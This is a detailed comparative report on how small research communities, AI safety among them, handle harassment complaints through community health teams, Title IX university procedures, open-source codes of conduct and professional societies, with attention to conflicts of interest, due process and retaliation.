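# How small research communities investigate misconduct: community health teams, universities, open-source projects and professional societies compared

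## Why complaints are hard to handle in a small research community

When someone at a large company reports that a colleague has mistreated them, the report usually goes to a human resources department, whose staff may never have met either person. In a small research field, whoever receives the report often knows one or both of them, and may share a house, a grant or a former boss with the person accused.

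Four kinds of body handle complaints under these conditions: community health teams, which serve a loose network of organisations and social circles; universities acting under the US law Title IX; committees that enforce codes of conduct in open-source software; and ethics boards of professional societies. AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has most of the features that make complaints hard to handle, and its organisations could borrow from any of the four.

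This report mainly covers harassment and abuse of power. The National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a review of research on US science, engineering and medicine, divides sexual harassment into gender harassment, unwanted sexual attention and sexual coercion. Gender harassment, which includes sexist remarks and crude or demeaning behaviour, is by far the most common type, so a complaint may describe months of small incidents, none of them decisive on its own. Abuse of power is broader and need not be sexual. For example, a supervisor may threaten to withhold a reference. The report also covers peer-review fraud and retaliation where the same bodies judge them.

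### What makes a community insular

An insular research community has four features that an outsider can check. It has few employers and funders. Its members' work, housing and friendships overlap. People get jobs through personal references. Leaving is hard because a reputation built inside the community counts for less elsewhere.

AI safety fits the first point well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had granted more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Other donors exist, but Lewars's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that what matters is whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if it withdrew, rather than how many donors there are.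 Often nobody could. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He advises donors and runs a fund, and he declares his interest in there being more funders.

Work and private life also overlap. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and says it is hard to imagine a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. A former member of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors pay for much of AI safety, gave TIME a similar description of the Bay Area in 2023. This overlap is not unique to the field, as academics often marry each other, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people managed these ties in good faith.

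Hiring also depends on personal connections. One independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier". That is a sensible way to save time, but it also means one person's private criticism of an applicant can end the application before anybody reads it.

University laboratories are the clearest example of how much a person can lose by leaving, because a student's project, funding and career advice may all come from one adviser. The National Academies quote a scientist who reported her adviser for psychological and physical harassment and said the department "gave us no choice but to leave". The adviser took on three more students the following year. Some people can leave more easily than others. An engineer who can train language models has plenty of offers outside AI safety, while someone whose speciality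 interests only a couple of donors does not.

Insularity reliably makes complaints harder to handle, which is a separate matter from how much harassment occurs. The National Academies name four conditions that raise the risk of harassment in academic science: male-dominated workplaces, organisations that tolerate harassment, trainees who depend on senior people, and isolated settings such as laboratories and field sites. Dependence and isolation overlap with insularity, but the other two can occur in a field of any size.

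### Four designs

A community health team handles interpersonal problems across organisations it does not control. The best-known one is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups. According to CEA's *What does "community health" mean?*, the team may talk to someone about their behaviour, keep them out of CEA's events, and inform other groups or employers about the problem. It is not CEA's human resources department. Its remit is vague because nobody keeps a list of who belongs to the movement, but *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* confirms that local groups could still bring it their problems in 2026. A manager on the team who signs as Chana wrote that "we aren't the EA police" and that the team does not see pursuing justice as its mission. Its influence comes largely from advising other people on their decisions.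 Because the community has so few funders and employers, this advice can harm a person as much as a formal penalty would.

Title IX is the US law against sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. Federal regulations set the outline of the complaints procedure, and each university runs its own version. The current regulations date from 2020. A federal court struck down a 2024 replacement, the US Department of Education declared the 2020 rule applicable again, and in May 2026 the National Women's Law Center dropped its attempt to restore the 2024 version. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Grievance process for formal complaints of sexual harassment* (2020) applies to students and staff, but only for conduct within the university's programme and against a person in the United States. A university must dismiss a Title IX complaint about anything else, although it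 may still act under its own code. Universities can expel students and dismiss professors, which community health teams, open-source projects and professional societies cannot do.

Open-source projects publish software that anyone may read, change and reuse, and their contributors may be volunteers or employees of rival firms. Many adopt a ready-made code of conduct. The Organization for Ethical Source (2025) maintains the most widespread one, the Contributor Covenant, and counts thousands of communities that use it, including Linux. Version 3.0, released in July 2025, puts more weight on repairing harm and bringing people back after an incident. The rules cover everyone who takes part in the project's spaces, and a code of conduct committee or team of moderators enforces them with consequences that escalate to a permanent ban. Each project has to write its own reporting and enforcement steps.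 According to the Contributor Covenant site, a code enforced unequally is worse than none. Some adopters barely have a committee. One small project's *Code of Conduct* directs reports to GitHub, the company that hosts the code.

A professional society is a membership body for a discipline, and its ethics board judges complaints about members. The board's usual sanctions are a reprimand, suspension or expulsion, and the society may also withdraw awards or bar someone from its meetings. Unlike a university, the society keeps its authority over a member who changes employers. But expulsion does not affect the person's job or grants, and the society may have no authority over non-members. Some societies have concentrated on their events. The American Educational Research Association committed itself to keeping all its meetings and activities free from harassment, according to its *National Academies’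 Report Calls on Academic Institutions to Overhaul Campus Culture* (2018). To judge how a member behaves in their own laboratory, a society also needs a board with the power to investigate.

### From intake to appeal

A full case has six stages, and informal bodies often merge or skip some of them.

Handling a complaint starts with intake, when someone receives a report and decides what to do with it. The complainant is the person said to have been harmed, whether or not they made the report themselves, and the respondent is the person accused. Under Title IX, a formal complaint obliges the university to notify both of them in writing and to investigate unless the complaint falls outside the rule. The person reporting has much more say at the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets them ask that the respondent never learn of the conversation,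 but warns that more secrecy leaves fewer steps open. Outsiders see very little of intake. A handler with a tie to the respondent can let a case lapse at this stage, leaving no record of a decision for anyone to appeal.

Interim measures protect people before there is a finding, for example by separating two colleagues or putting one on leave. The 2020 rule lets a university remove a respondent in an emergency only if it analyses the individual risk and finds an immediate threat to someone's physical health or safety. The respondent may challenge the removal immediately. Separating people is fairly simple on a campus, but in a non-profit of eight people with one office, it means somebody stops coming to work and everyone else will guess why.

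An investigator then gathers messages and documents and interviews witnesses, who in a small field are likely to be friends of one party or both. Next, a decision-maker, who may be one person or a panel, decides whether the conduct broke a rule. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. "Preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not, while "clear and convincing" means considerably more certain than that. If the finding goes against the respondent, a sanction follows, such as a ban, dismissal or loss of membership. On appeal, someone new reviews the outcome. Title IX guarantees both parties an appeal on three grounds: a procedural error that affected the result, bias in the people who ran the case that affected the result, or new evidence that could have affected it.

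### Three tests

A conflict of interest is a tie of friendship, money, employment or reputation that could bias someone handling a case. Recusal means stepping aside because of one. CEA's list is a fair guide to which ties should count. It includes close friends, present and past partners, housemates, anyone who has personally funded the handler, and possibly people with similar ties through the handler's partner or close family. It also names institutional conflicts, such as a complaint about the handler's superiors or a major funder of the team. A design passes this test if it puts the disqualifying ties in writing, checks for them at intake, and has a substitute without such ties available even when the complaint concerns its own leadership or main donor. These rules have to cover informal handling too. TIME reported on a mediator who dealt with a claim of sexual coercion against a man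 she was dating; she replied that she had not considered it an official mediation.

To meet the standard of due process, or fair procedure, a design must give the respondent enough detail to answer the accusation, access to the evidence, a chance to respond before the decision, an impartial decision-maker who did not run the investigation, and an appeal to another person. People disagree about how much of this a voluntary community owes anyone. A commenter replying to Chana argued that the standard should differ greatly from that of criminal justice, because the accused stands to lose status and professional opportunities, not their liberty. That argument seems right for a ban from one conference, but it is much weaker where three or four organisations provide nearly all the jobs and share what they hear.

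Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported misconduct or took part in a case. Firing a complainant is easy to recognise, but a community built on personal recommendation makes it easy to retaliate in less obvious ways, such as giving a lukewarm reference or withholding an invitation. Many of the women who spoke to TIME asked for anonymity for this reason, saying that few people and organisations control the desirable jobs. A design passes if it forbids retaliation against complainants, witnesses and anyone who reports on another's behalf, if somebody checks on those people after the case closes, and if it can impose a meaningful penalty on a senior person who breaks the rule.

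The second and third tests conflict. Hiding a complainant's identity guards against retaliation, but a respondent can hardly answer a complaint without knowing who made it or which evening it concerns. In a large organisation, an investigator can sometimes withhold the name and still describe what happened, but in a group of twenty, the description identifies the complainant.

### An illustration: finding three people without ties

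Suppose, for illustration, that any two members of a community have a disqualifying tie with probability 0.3, and that ties are independent. The probability that a panellist has no tie to either the complainant or the respondent is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The probability that all three members of a panel have no such ties is 0.49³, or about 0.12, so roughly seven panels in eight would include someone who ought to step aside.

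Recusal can solve this problem if candidates' ties are independent of one another. In that case, at least three of ten willing candidates will be free of ties about 94% of the time.

Real ties cluster, however. People who share an office also share friends, landlords and funders. Suppose the same community is split into two equal circles, with a tie probability of 0.55 within each circle and 0.05 between them. The average over all pairs is still 0.3. Suppose also that the complainant and the respondent belong to the same circle, as they often will, since people mostly come into conflict with those they see.

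| Where the panellists come from | One panellist free of both ties | All three free |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, ties independent | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Anywhere, ties clustered | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| The parties' own circle | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| The other circle | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Organisations rarely draw a panel at random. They ask people they know, who are usually close to the parties too, and the chance that no panel member has ties to either party then falls below one in a hundred. Replacing members who recuse themselves often doesn't solve the problem, because the substitutes have the same friends as the people they replace. Ten candidates from the parties' own circle include three people without ties only about a third of the time. Clustering slightly improves the odds for a randomly drawn panel, because the same people tend to have ties to both parties, which leaves more people with ties to neither.

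Funding can reduce the chance of finding a panel without conflicts of interest below any figure in the table. If the respondent controls the grant that pays every available panellist, all the panellists have a conflict, and the chance is zero however many candidates come forward. Someone from outside the community then has to hear the case. CEA mentions an outside second opinion as one possibility when its team faces an institutional conflict.

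### What each kind of evidence can show

Written rules show what an organisation has promised, but not whether it keeps the promise. Case reports show how a procedure works under strain, but they are unrepresentative. The commenter who raised criminal justice in reply to Chana also pointed out that a case the team handled badly might become widely known, while one it handled well would probably stay private. In court rulings, judges assess a procedure against the law after hearing both sides, but early in a case they often have to assume that the plaintiff's account is true. Only people who can afford a lawsuit get that far.

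Surveys reach people who never reported anything, but their totals vary widely with the definition of harassment and with who chooses to answer. Experiments can isolate what makes someone more willing to report, usually in a hypothetical case with no career at stake. Models such as the panel calculation show what follows from an assumption, but only a count of actual ties could show whether 0.3 is close to the true figure for a given community.

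## Written rules: universities under Title IX

Universities in the United States have less freedom to design their own procedure than the other three kinds of body. The 2020 Title IX rule sets who may judge a sexual harassment complaint, what each side can read before the hearing and who asks the questions there. Most of the rule is in one long section of federal regulation, 106.45, which gives a good idea of how many people and weeks a full procedure takes.

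### Reporting and filing

A university must act once it has "actual knowledge" of sexual harassment, which means a report has reached the Title IX coordinator, who runs the procedure, or an official with authority to correct the problem. The definitions in section 106.30, which CustomsMobile reproduces, exclude anyone who only has a duty to pass reports on. A student who confides in a postdoc has therefore not yet triggered the university's duty to act.

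From that point, section 106.44 forbids the university to be "deliberately indifferent", which means responding in a way that is clearly unreasonable given what it knows. The coordinator must contact the complainant and discuss supportive measures. These are free and non-punitive, such as counselling, a later deadline, a different office, or an instruction that both people avoid each other. The complainant can have them without filing a formal complaint, and a university that provides none must record its reasons. A new adviser would help most when the respondent is a doctoral student's adviser, but the department may not have another expert in the subject.

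An investigation requires a formal complaint, a document that alleges harassment and asks the university to investigate. Either the complainant files it or the coordinator signs it. The coordinator may sign one even if the complainant doesn't want to proceed, which could matter when several people have reported the same professor and none wants to be the first to file.

The university then sends both parties written notice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the notice must include the names of the people involved, the alleged conduct, and its date and place, as far as the university knows them. It must arrive early enough for the respondent to prepare before the first interview, and it must state that the university presumes the respondent not responsible until the case ends. If the university knows the complainant's name, the respondent therefore learns it at this point. Complainants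 who want only supportive measures, rather than a finding, can often keep their names from the respondent.

Universities can offer mediation only after a formal complaint and with both parties' written consent. Either party can withdraw before they agree on a resolution. The rule bans mediation when a student accuses an employee, so a colleague cannot arrange a private conversation to settle a student's complaint against a professor.

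### Evidence, hearing and decision

The university carries the burden of proof and has to gather the evidence itself, though both parties may bring witnesses and documents. The investigator sends each side all the evidence directly related to the allegations, including anything the university does not plan to rely on, and both have at least ten days to reply in writing. The investigator then completes a report summarising the relevant evidence, which the parties receive at least ten days before the hearing.

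Because of these two periods, at least 20 days pass between the university sharing the evidence and holding the hearing. The rule sets no deadline for the whole case. Each university chooses its own "reasonably prompt" time frames and may extend them for a good reason, such as a police investigation or an absent witness.

Sharing the evidence lets the respondent answer it, but small laboratories will find this step the hardest. Before any finding is made, the university gives the professor whatever a labmate told the investigator about them, while the labmate still needs a reference. The university cannot order either side to keep quiet about the allegations, so a complainant is free to warn others or look for witnesses, and a well-connected respondent is free to contact people across the field with their own version.

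Universities must then hold a live hearing. Each party's adviser questions the other party and the witnesses directly and aloud, and the parties may never do this themselves. The university must let each party choose anyone as an adviser, including a lawyer. If a party comes without one, the university supplies a free adviser to do the questioning. The decision-maker rules on whether each question is relevant before anyone answers it, and must exclude nearly all questions about the complainant's sexual history. Either party can insist on separate rooms with a video link, and the university must keep a recording or transcript.

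The original text also required decision-makers to disregard every statement from a person who refused cross-examination. A federal court struck out that requirement in 2021, so a panel may now consider a message or an interview from someone who did not attend the hearing.

The university chooses its standard of proof, either preponderance of the evidence or clear and convincing evidence, but it must use the same one in every sexual harassment case, whether the accused is a professor or an undergraduate. The written decision sets out the facts, the reasoning on each allegation and any sanction, and both parties receive it at the same time.

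Either side may then appeal to someone who had no part in the case, and a complainant may also appeal if the university dismisses the complaint without a hearing. The rules guarantee an appeal on grounds of procedural error, bias or new evidence. They don't guarantee one to a party who simply thinks the panel believed the wrong person, although a university may add grounds if it offers them to both sides.

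### Biased officials and retaliation

The rule bars anyone with a conflict of interest or bias from serving as coordinator, investigator, decision-maker or mediator. The mediator in TIME's account, who was dating the accused man, would have been ineligible. Universities must also train these people to serve impartially, and must publish the training materials.

Section 106.45 does not list the ties that count as a conflict of interest. CEA's list of housemates, former partners and personal funders is more useful to a coordinator who has to decide whether a co-author from six years ago may hear a case. The bias clause covers individuals but not the university's own interest in keeping a professor who brings in large grants, and the university may employ every official in the case.

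The decision-maker cannot be the coordinator or the investigator, and the person who hears the appeal cannot be any of these three. Since the coordinator may also investigate, a case needs at least three officials without ties to the parties. Three such people were hard to find in the hypothetical community used in the earlier calculation. A university with thousands of employees can choose them from, say, the law faculty and the library. A non-profit of eight people has no one without ties left to fill the second role, and would have to hire from outside.

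Section 106.71 bans retaliation. No university "or other person" may intimidate, threaten, coerce or discriminate against someone for reporting, testifying, assisting or refusing to take part. A university also may not charge a complainant with another offence, such as underage drinking on the night in question, to deter them. The university may still punish someone for a deliberate and material lie, but losing the case does not by itself prove that they lied.

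As written, the rule against retaliation covers everyone it should, but the person who suffers retaliation has to notice it, prove it and file another complaint. The rule does not require anyone to check on witnesses six months later, and less obvious retaliation rarely leaves proof. The complainant's university also has little power over a friend of the respondent who retaliates from another institution.

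### The dispute over live hearings

The requirement that advisers cross-examine the parties is more disputed than most of the rule's other procedural steps. Supporters point out that universities often get cases in which two people were alone, their accounts conflict, and no document settles the matter, so the decision-maker has to judge who is credible. Courts test credibility by having each person questioned live about gaps and contradictions, and supporters argue that a respondent who may lose a degree or a career has a strong claim to the same method.

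Supporters also point to conflicts of interest, since a panel that works for the university may avoid an awkward question that a party's chosen adviser has every reason to ask. The Defense of Freedom Institute, a conservative policy group, counts the live hearing and the chance to cross-examine among the 2020 rule's main provisions (DFI, 2025). FIRE, a free-speech group that campaigns for accused students' procedural rights, described the 2024 replacement as a threat to due process. In its original proposal, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Sex in Education Programs* (2018), the Department argued more broadly that mandatory checks would make investigations fair and impartial, and that complainants would gain control because they decide whether to start the formal process.

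Survivors' advocates reply that many complainants will use that control to stay silent. Knott (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Formally Rescinds Biden Title IX Rule* that their groups have said the 2020 rule made it harder for victims to report and put other barriers in their way. The prospect of hostile questions from someone the respondent picked is an obvious deterrent. Campus hearings also lack much of what limits cross-examination in court, such as a judge and full rules of evidence. A professor can hire an experienced litigator, while a student who can't afford one may have to rely on an administrator the university provides.

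The free choice of adviser creates a further problem in a small field. The respondent may bring a senior colleague, and a doctoral student could then be cross-examined by somebody who will later review their papers or grant applications. Nothing in section 106.45 rules this out. The ban on conflicts of interest applies to the people running the case, not to advisers.

For schools, the 2020 rule already uses written questions instead of questioning by advisers. Each side submits questions, the decision-maker puts the relevant ones to the other side and passes on the answers, and both sides get a limited round of follow-ups. The 2024 rule let universities do something similar, with the decision-maker asking the questions in person. Both methods still test each account without a hostile adviser asking the questions. But a neutral questioner may soften a question or fail to press when needed,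 and both methods depend on the questioner being neutral.

The two sides disagree partly about whom to trust and partly about facts, such as how much an untrained adviser's questions improve accuracy and how many complaints the prospect of a hearing deters. The case for letting a party's own adviser ask the questions is strong when the panel's employer has a stake in the result. It is much weaker when the panel comes from outside, because its members have no reason to protect anyone. Judges have disagreed about how much questioning fairness requires.

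### Fifteen years of changes

Federal policy has moved back and forth on these points. *2024 Title IX Higher Ed Regs Presentation*, a set of training slides for university staff, lists the main dates: a letter from the Department in 2011, another in 2017, and new regulations in August 2020 and August 2024. The 2011 letter, which was guidance rather than regulation, told universities to use the preponderance standard. The Department withdrew it in 2017 and let universities choose between the two standards while it wrote a formal rule.

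| Federal policy | Standard of proof | Live hearing | Can one person investigate and decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 letter | Preponderance | Optional | Yes |
| 2017 interim guidance | Either | Optional | Yes |
| 2020 rule | Either, but the same for students and staff | Compulsory, with questions from advisers | No |
| 2024 rule | Preponderance, unless comparable cases use clear and convincing | Optional | Yes |

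The 2024 rule only partly restored the 2011 standard of proof. According to *Quick Reference Highlighting Key Differences Between the 2024 and 2020 Title IX* (2025), a university could keep the higher standard only if it used that standard in all comparable proceedings, such as those about race discrimination or physical assault. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) highlighted the other two changes, the single investigator and the end of compulsory hearings, in its account of the ruling that struck down the rule.

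On 9 January 2025, a federal court in Kentucky struck down the entire 2024 Title IX rule, including its harassment procedures, although most of the public argument had been about the rule's protection of transgender students. *Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books* (Modan, 2026) reports that eight courts had already blocked the rule in 2024 and that a second court also struck it down in early 2025.

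Universities then had to change procedure partway through cases. Craig Trainor, the Department's acting head of civil rights, wrote to schools and universities telling them to re-evaluate open investigations immediately (Trainor, in *Title IX Dear Colleague Letter Enforcement of 2020 Regulations*). A complainant who had come forward in autumn 2024, expecting questions from a university official, could now be questioned by the respondent's lawyer.

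NWLC tried to save the harassment provisions through two clients, a legal services organisation and an anonymous student. The student's claim ended when her university finished its investigation, before the judges had decided whether to let the two clients join the case. The last appeal was over by the end of May 2026, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026).

On 28 September 2026 the Department announced that it was formally repealing the 2024 rule and reinstating the 2020 one. In the Federal Register, the government's official journal, it described this as "no essential legal or policy determination" beyond recognising that the 2024 rule was not in force. Knott reports that the Department made four minor changes to the 2020 text to comply with other court orders and changes of policy. Universities must therefore now follow the procedure above. The Department plans further amendments,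 but the ones it has described concern the definition of sex rather than hearings or evidence.

### Who checks the universities

The Department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule and can in principle take away a university's federal money. The office has had less capacity since March 2025, when the Department closed seven of its twelve regional branches and put about half of its staff on leave, though the Department called many of them back that December.

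The office has also been busy with other work. In 2026 it withdrew parts of earlier settlements with schools over gender identity, as the U.S. Department of Education announced, and opened investigations into medical school admissions. *Back to School*, by Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Jenner & Block, predicted that gender identity and Title IX would remain among the main areas of federal activity in the coming academic year. None of this measures how quickly the office would handle a graduate student's complaint about a supervisor, but it gives the student little reason to expect a quick answer.

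Even a fully staffed office would let most decisions stand. The Department checks whether the university followed the procedure. Under section 106.44, it will not treat a university's finding as evidence of discrimination solely because Department officials would have weighed the evidence differently. A complainant or respondent who thinks the panel got the facts wrong can only appeal within the university and then, if they can afford it, sue.

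### What the rule leaves out

The definition of sexual harassment is narrow. It covers an employee who makes a benefit conditional on sex, as well as sexual assault, stalking, and dating or domestic violence. Other conduct counts only if it is so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies someone equal access to education. Gender harassment, which the National Academies found to be the most common type, often consists of remarks that can drive a person out of a laboratory over two years but are hard to fit under that standard. Abuse of power, such as a threat to withhold a reference, is outside the rule if it has no sexual or sex-based element.

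Whether the Title IX rule applies depends on where the conduct happened as well as what it was. The rule covers only conduct in the United States, so it does not apply when a supervisor assaults a student at a conference in Vienna or on fieldwork in Kenya, even if both work for the same American university. Within the country, it applies only if the university had substantial control over both the respondent and the setting. A campus office counts as such a setting, as does a building owned by an officially recognised student society, but a private flat or a party after a workshop usually does not.

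The complainant must also be taking part in the university's programme, or trying to, when they file, which excludes a visitor who has gone home for good. The university may drop a case if the respondent resigns or graduates, so a professor who expects an adverse finding can sometimes leave before the university makes it and move to the next employer with a clean record.

A doctoral student might spend the summer on an AI safety fellowship in Berkeley, live in a shared house and receive unwanted advances there from a researcher at an AI company. The student's university controls neither the house nor the researcher. If the fellowship takes no federal money, Title IX does not apply to it either. The university's code of conduct helps only when the respondent is one of its students or employees. The detailed protections of section 106.45 therefore cover the laboratory but leave out much of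 the social life around it, where a good part of the misconduct in an insular field starts.

England has taken a different approach. Since August 2025, condition E6 of the Office for Students, the regulator with which English universities register, has covered harassment in general as well as sexual misconduct. It requires universities to publish their procedures in one place, train staff and students, and fund enough people to do the work. Investigations must be credible and fair, but each university chooses the form of its hearings and need not allow cross-examination by advisers. Two of the requirements would be useful in any small research field. Universities may not use non-disclosure agreements to silence people about these incidents, and they must take credible steps to protect students from conflicts of interest and abuse of power in intimate relationships with staff who teach or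 supervise them. Banning such relationships is one way to comply. But the condition is meant to protect students, so a postdoc with a complaint against the head of the laboratory still depends on the university's procedures for employees.

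## Written rules: community health teams, open-source projects and professional societies

Universities follow a procedure set by federal regulation. Community health teams, open-source projects and professional societies write their own procedures and enforce them by withholding things they control, such as a conference ticket, a membership or permission to change a project's code. Some of them also cover places that Title IX does not. The doctoral student who received unwanted advances in a shared house in Berkeley could report them to the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), regardless of who employs the respondent or owns the house.

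### A team that mostly advises

Three community liaisons take most of the team's reports. According to Wise, Low and Darnell (2024) in *Contact people for the EA community*, a liaison usually answers questions about confidentiality, listens, and talks through possible steps, which include speaking to the respondent, telling a local organiser, or going to an employer's human resources department or the police. In one of their fictionalised examples, a man found a stranger's criticism of his career choice needlessly harsh. A liaison emailed the critic, who apologised through the team. In another, a woman reported sexist remarks but wanted the team to act only if someone else complained. Nobody did, so the team took no action.

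The team has little power of its own. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team does not control admission to CEA's conferences and has to ask the admissions staff to keep someone out. It can warn other organisations about someone, but an independent employer can ignore the warning. Because most of the people it deals with do not work for CEA, it cannot make a witness answer questions or a respondent hand over messages.

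The person reporting largely decides how far a case goes. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's confidentiality policy, the community health team may ask for permission to do more, but it accepts a refusal, with some exceptions. If several people report the same situation, the team may use the accounts of those who agree to share them. It may also break a confidence when someone is in serious danger, which it had done once between 2015 and August 2024, or when the law requires it. Some cases involving staff of Effective Ventures, which the policy names as CEA's parent organisation, go to that organisation, which can discipline an employee against the wishes of the person reporting. Anyone unsure whether the respondent works there can email the name to an assistant, along with a few others to disguise it, and get an answer without telling a caseworker anything.

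This control makes it safer to come forward, but it disadvantages the respondent, who has no published right to learn of a complaint, see the evidence or reply before the team acts. Chana wrote in 2023 that the team sometimes refuses to take a step because it lacks permission to ask for the other side of the story. That restraint helps respondents, but it depends on the judgement of whoever handles the case. A commenter on the post by Wise and colleagues complained that the team had speculated about them with other people and never contacted them. Low apologised and explained that confidentiality sometimes prevents the team from talking to the person concerned at all. The published policies set no standard of proof, do not separate the investigator from the decision-maker and provide no appeal, though Chana mentioned that the team can review some cases again.

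CEA's list of disqualifying ties is good, but the rule that goes with it covers only ties to the respondent. A team member with such a tie will try to hand the case to a colleague. A complainant can choose to write to someone else on the team, but a respondent who doesn't know about the case cannot object to a handler who is the complainant's best friend.

The gap matters more when there are only three liaisons. Suppose they and both parties belong to the same circle in the earlier hypothetical community, where any two people have a disqualifying tie with probability 0.55. The chance that at least one liaison has no tie to the respondent is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. The chance that at least one has no tie to either party is 1 − (1 − 0.45²)³, or about 49%. In about half of such cases, all three liaisons would therefore have a tie to someone involved, but the published policy mentions an outside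 opinion only for institutional conflicts. An update from Community Health and Special Projects, as the team was then called, reports that by 2023 one of its members had built a tool that maps shared board members, staff and advisers across the movement's organisations. The tool could show that a liaison and a respondent sit on the same board, but it would miss personal ties, such as having once lived together.

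Complaints about the team's superiors are harder still. The team would ask CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as hiring an outsider for a second opinion, so the people choosing the outsider may work closely with the respondent. A complaint about a team member goes to the team's manager, the manager's boss or the head of CEA. The team is still part of CEA, though in 2023 it was considering leaving, which might have made it more independent but could have made coordination harder.

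The moderators of the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, have a looser rule. In *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*, Cheng (2025) explains that the community is so closely connected that a moderator will often know someone in a dispute. A moderator with a conflict should let a colleague lead the case but may still give an opinion, although someone whose partner or employer is involved should avoid even appearing to press for a result. Cheng, who heads the moderators and works for CEA, acknowledges being able to veto decisions that concern CEA. The rule seems tolerable when moderators are deciding whether to delete a comment, but in a harassment case, an opinion from the respondent's friend could decide whom the others believe.

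### The Contributor Covenant: penalties without much procedure

CEA publishes no scale of penalties. The Contributor Covenant has a ladder with four steps in its latest version, 3.0:

1. **Warning.** Moderators send a private written warning after one incident or a series of them. The person might repair the harm with a private apology.
2. **Temporarily limited activities.** After a repeat or a more serious first violation, the person gets a cooling-off period, which may apply only to certain channels or to contact with certain people.
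3. **Temporary suspension.** After a pattern of violations or a single serious one, the person has to leave for a time and meet conditions before returning.
4. **Permanent ban.** The person loses access to every community space. Moderators should use this rarely, and the ladder offers no way to repair the harm at this point.

Moderators may skip the lower steps, and the Contributor Covenant's adoption guide invites projects that already have an enforcement process to use it instead.

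The Contributor Covenant covers investigation in only a few sentences. Moderators may read messages and logs and interview witnesses, and they keep enforcement private unless the parties agree to tell the community. It has no rules on recusal, notice to the respondent, access to evidence, the standard of proof, appeals or retaliation, and some projects never add any. One project's copy directs every report to a single maintainer (one of the people who run the project) by direct message on GitHub, so someone with a complaint about that maintainer has nobody else to write to.

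In its answers to critics, the Contributor Covenant site defends leaving so much to maintainers by arguing that, without a code, a maintainer can remove any contributor for any reason or none, so a published standard at least makes an arbitrary decision easier to recognise. That is a fair point about a project with one owner. But the site also advises people accused of a violation to "trust the project maintainers to act in a fair and just manner", and suggests that anyone who can't should consider not taking part. Moving to another project is fairly easy for a hobbyist but may be impossible for a researcher whose whole field uses the software.

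Adopters wanted different things from version 3.0. The Organization for Ethical Source quotes one survey respondent who asked for moderators to have powers beyond those in the code and another who feared that contributors would see it as a "unidirectional document".

### The Python Software Foundation: recusal first, the respondent last

The Python Software Foundation (PSF), the non-profit behind the Python programming language, has written down many of the steps that the Covenant leaves open. A working group of volunteers receives reports by email. Under the PSF's reporting procedure, anyone worried about a conflict of interest can write directly to one of three named responders or to any board member. If more than two responders have to step aside, another board member fills in.

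Under the Python Software Foundation's enforcement procedure, members with a tie to either side must recuse themselves before the case is discussed. Such ties include managers, relatives, friends, romantic partners, a partner's other partners, direct clients, close colleagues and a maintainer who regularly reviews the member's contributions. Being merely acquainted with someone does not disqualify a member. Members need not explain a conflict, and their colleagues should not ask, so someone can step aside without revealing a private relationship.

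The procedure also keeps the files away from members with conflicts. Each case gets a random code name, such as "stunned bulb", and the shared list of cases is vague enough that a member who has stepped aside learns nothing from it. The PSF advises against archived mailing lists, because a new member could look up old reports about a friend. New members instead receive the names of people in past reports and declare any conflicts before they see the files. The disadvantage is that every new volunteer learns who has faced a complaint. A small non-profit could adopt most of these precautions in an afternoon, at almost no cost.

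Members without a conflict decide by a two-thirds majority. The procedure lists ten voting members but sets no minimum number who must vote on a case. If all ten came from the parties' own circle in the earlier calculation, about two on average would have no ties, and those two could recommend a permanent ban.

The working group contacts the respondent only after voting on a penalty and asking the moderators of the relevant online space to approve it. Its email describes the behaviour, the harm it did, the changes the group expects, and any penalty. The email withholds the reporter's name, and the group discourages the respondent from contacting the reporter. If the respondent supplies more context, the group may reconsider. This order is reasonable for an abusive post on a public mailing list, where everyone can read the evidence. In a dispute about a private conversation, however, the group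 votes after hearing only one person's account, and it may be reluctant to change its mind when it hears the other's.

The enforcement procedure doesn't set a standard of proof or allow an appeal to anyone who wasn't involved in the original decision. If the moderators reject a recommendation, the working group may tell the PSF's board, but the procedure doesn't give respondents that option. The PSF asks people to mention any fear of retaliation when they report. It admits that a respondent may guess who complained about a one-to-one incident even after the group removes identifying details. In some cases the group can combine several anonymised reports and act on the pattern, which makes each person who reported harder to identify.

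A member of the working group wrote *What the PSF Conduct WG does* (snarky.ca) to correct the impression that the group hands out orders. It mostly advises other Python groups that ask for help, and it cannot compel any of them, or the board, to do anything. The board could revoke someone's membership, but the member knew of no case where it had. The working group also records violations that other groups report, hoping to spot people who cause trouble in several groups, but few groups send reports.

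The same member says that most groups that ask for a recommendation seem to follow it. CEA's team has this kind of influence too, and in both cases it makes responsibility unclear. The group that imposes a ban can point to the experts who recommended it, and the experts can reply that they only gave advice. A respondent may struggle to find out whose decision to contest.

The working group also chooses its own members. Under the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Code of Conduct Workgroup Charter*, volunteers introduce themselves by email and existing members vote on them, so members could easily choose their friends. But the group reports to the board every month and has committed to publishing annual reports. The first, *PSF Code of Conduct Working Group Shares First Transparency Report* (2025), covers 2024.

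### How projects divide the work

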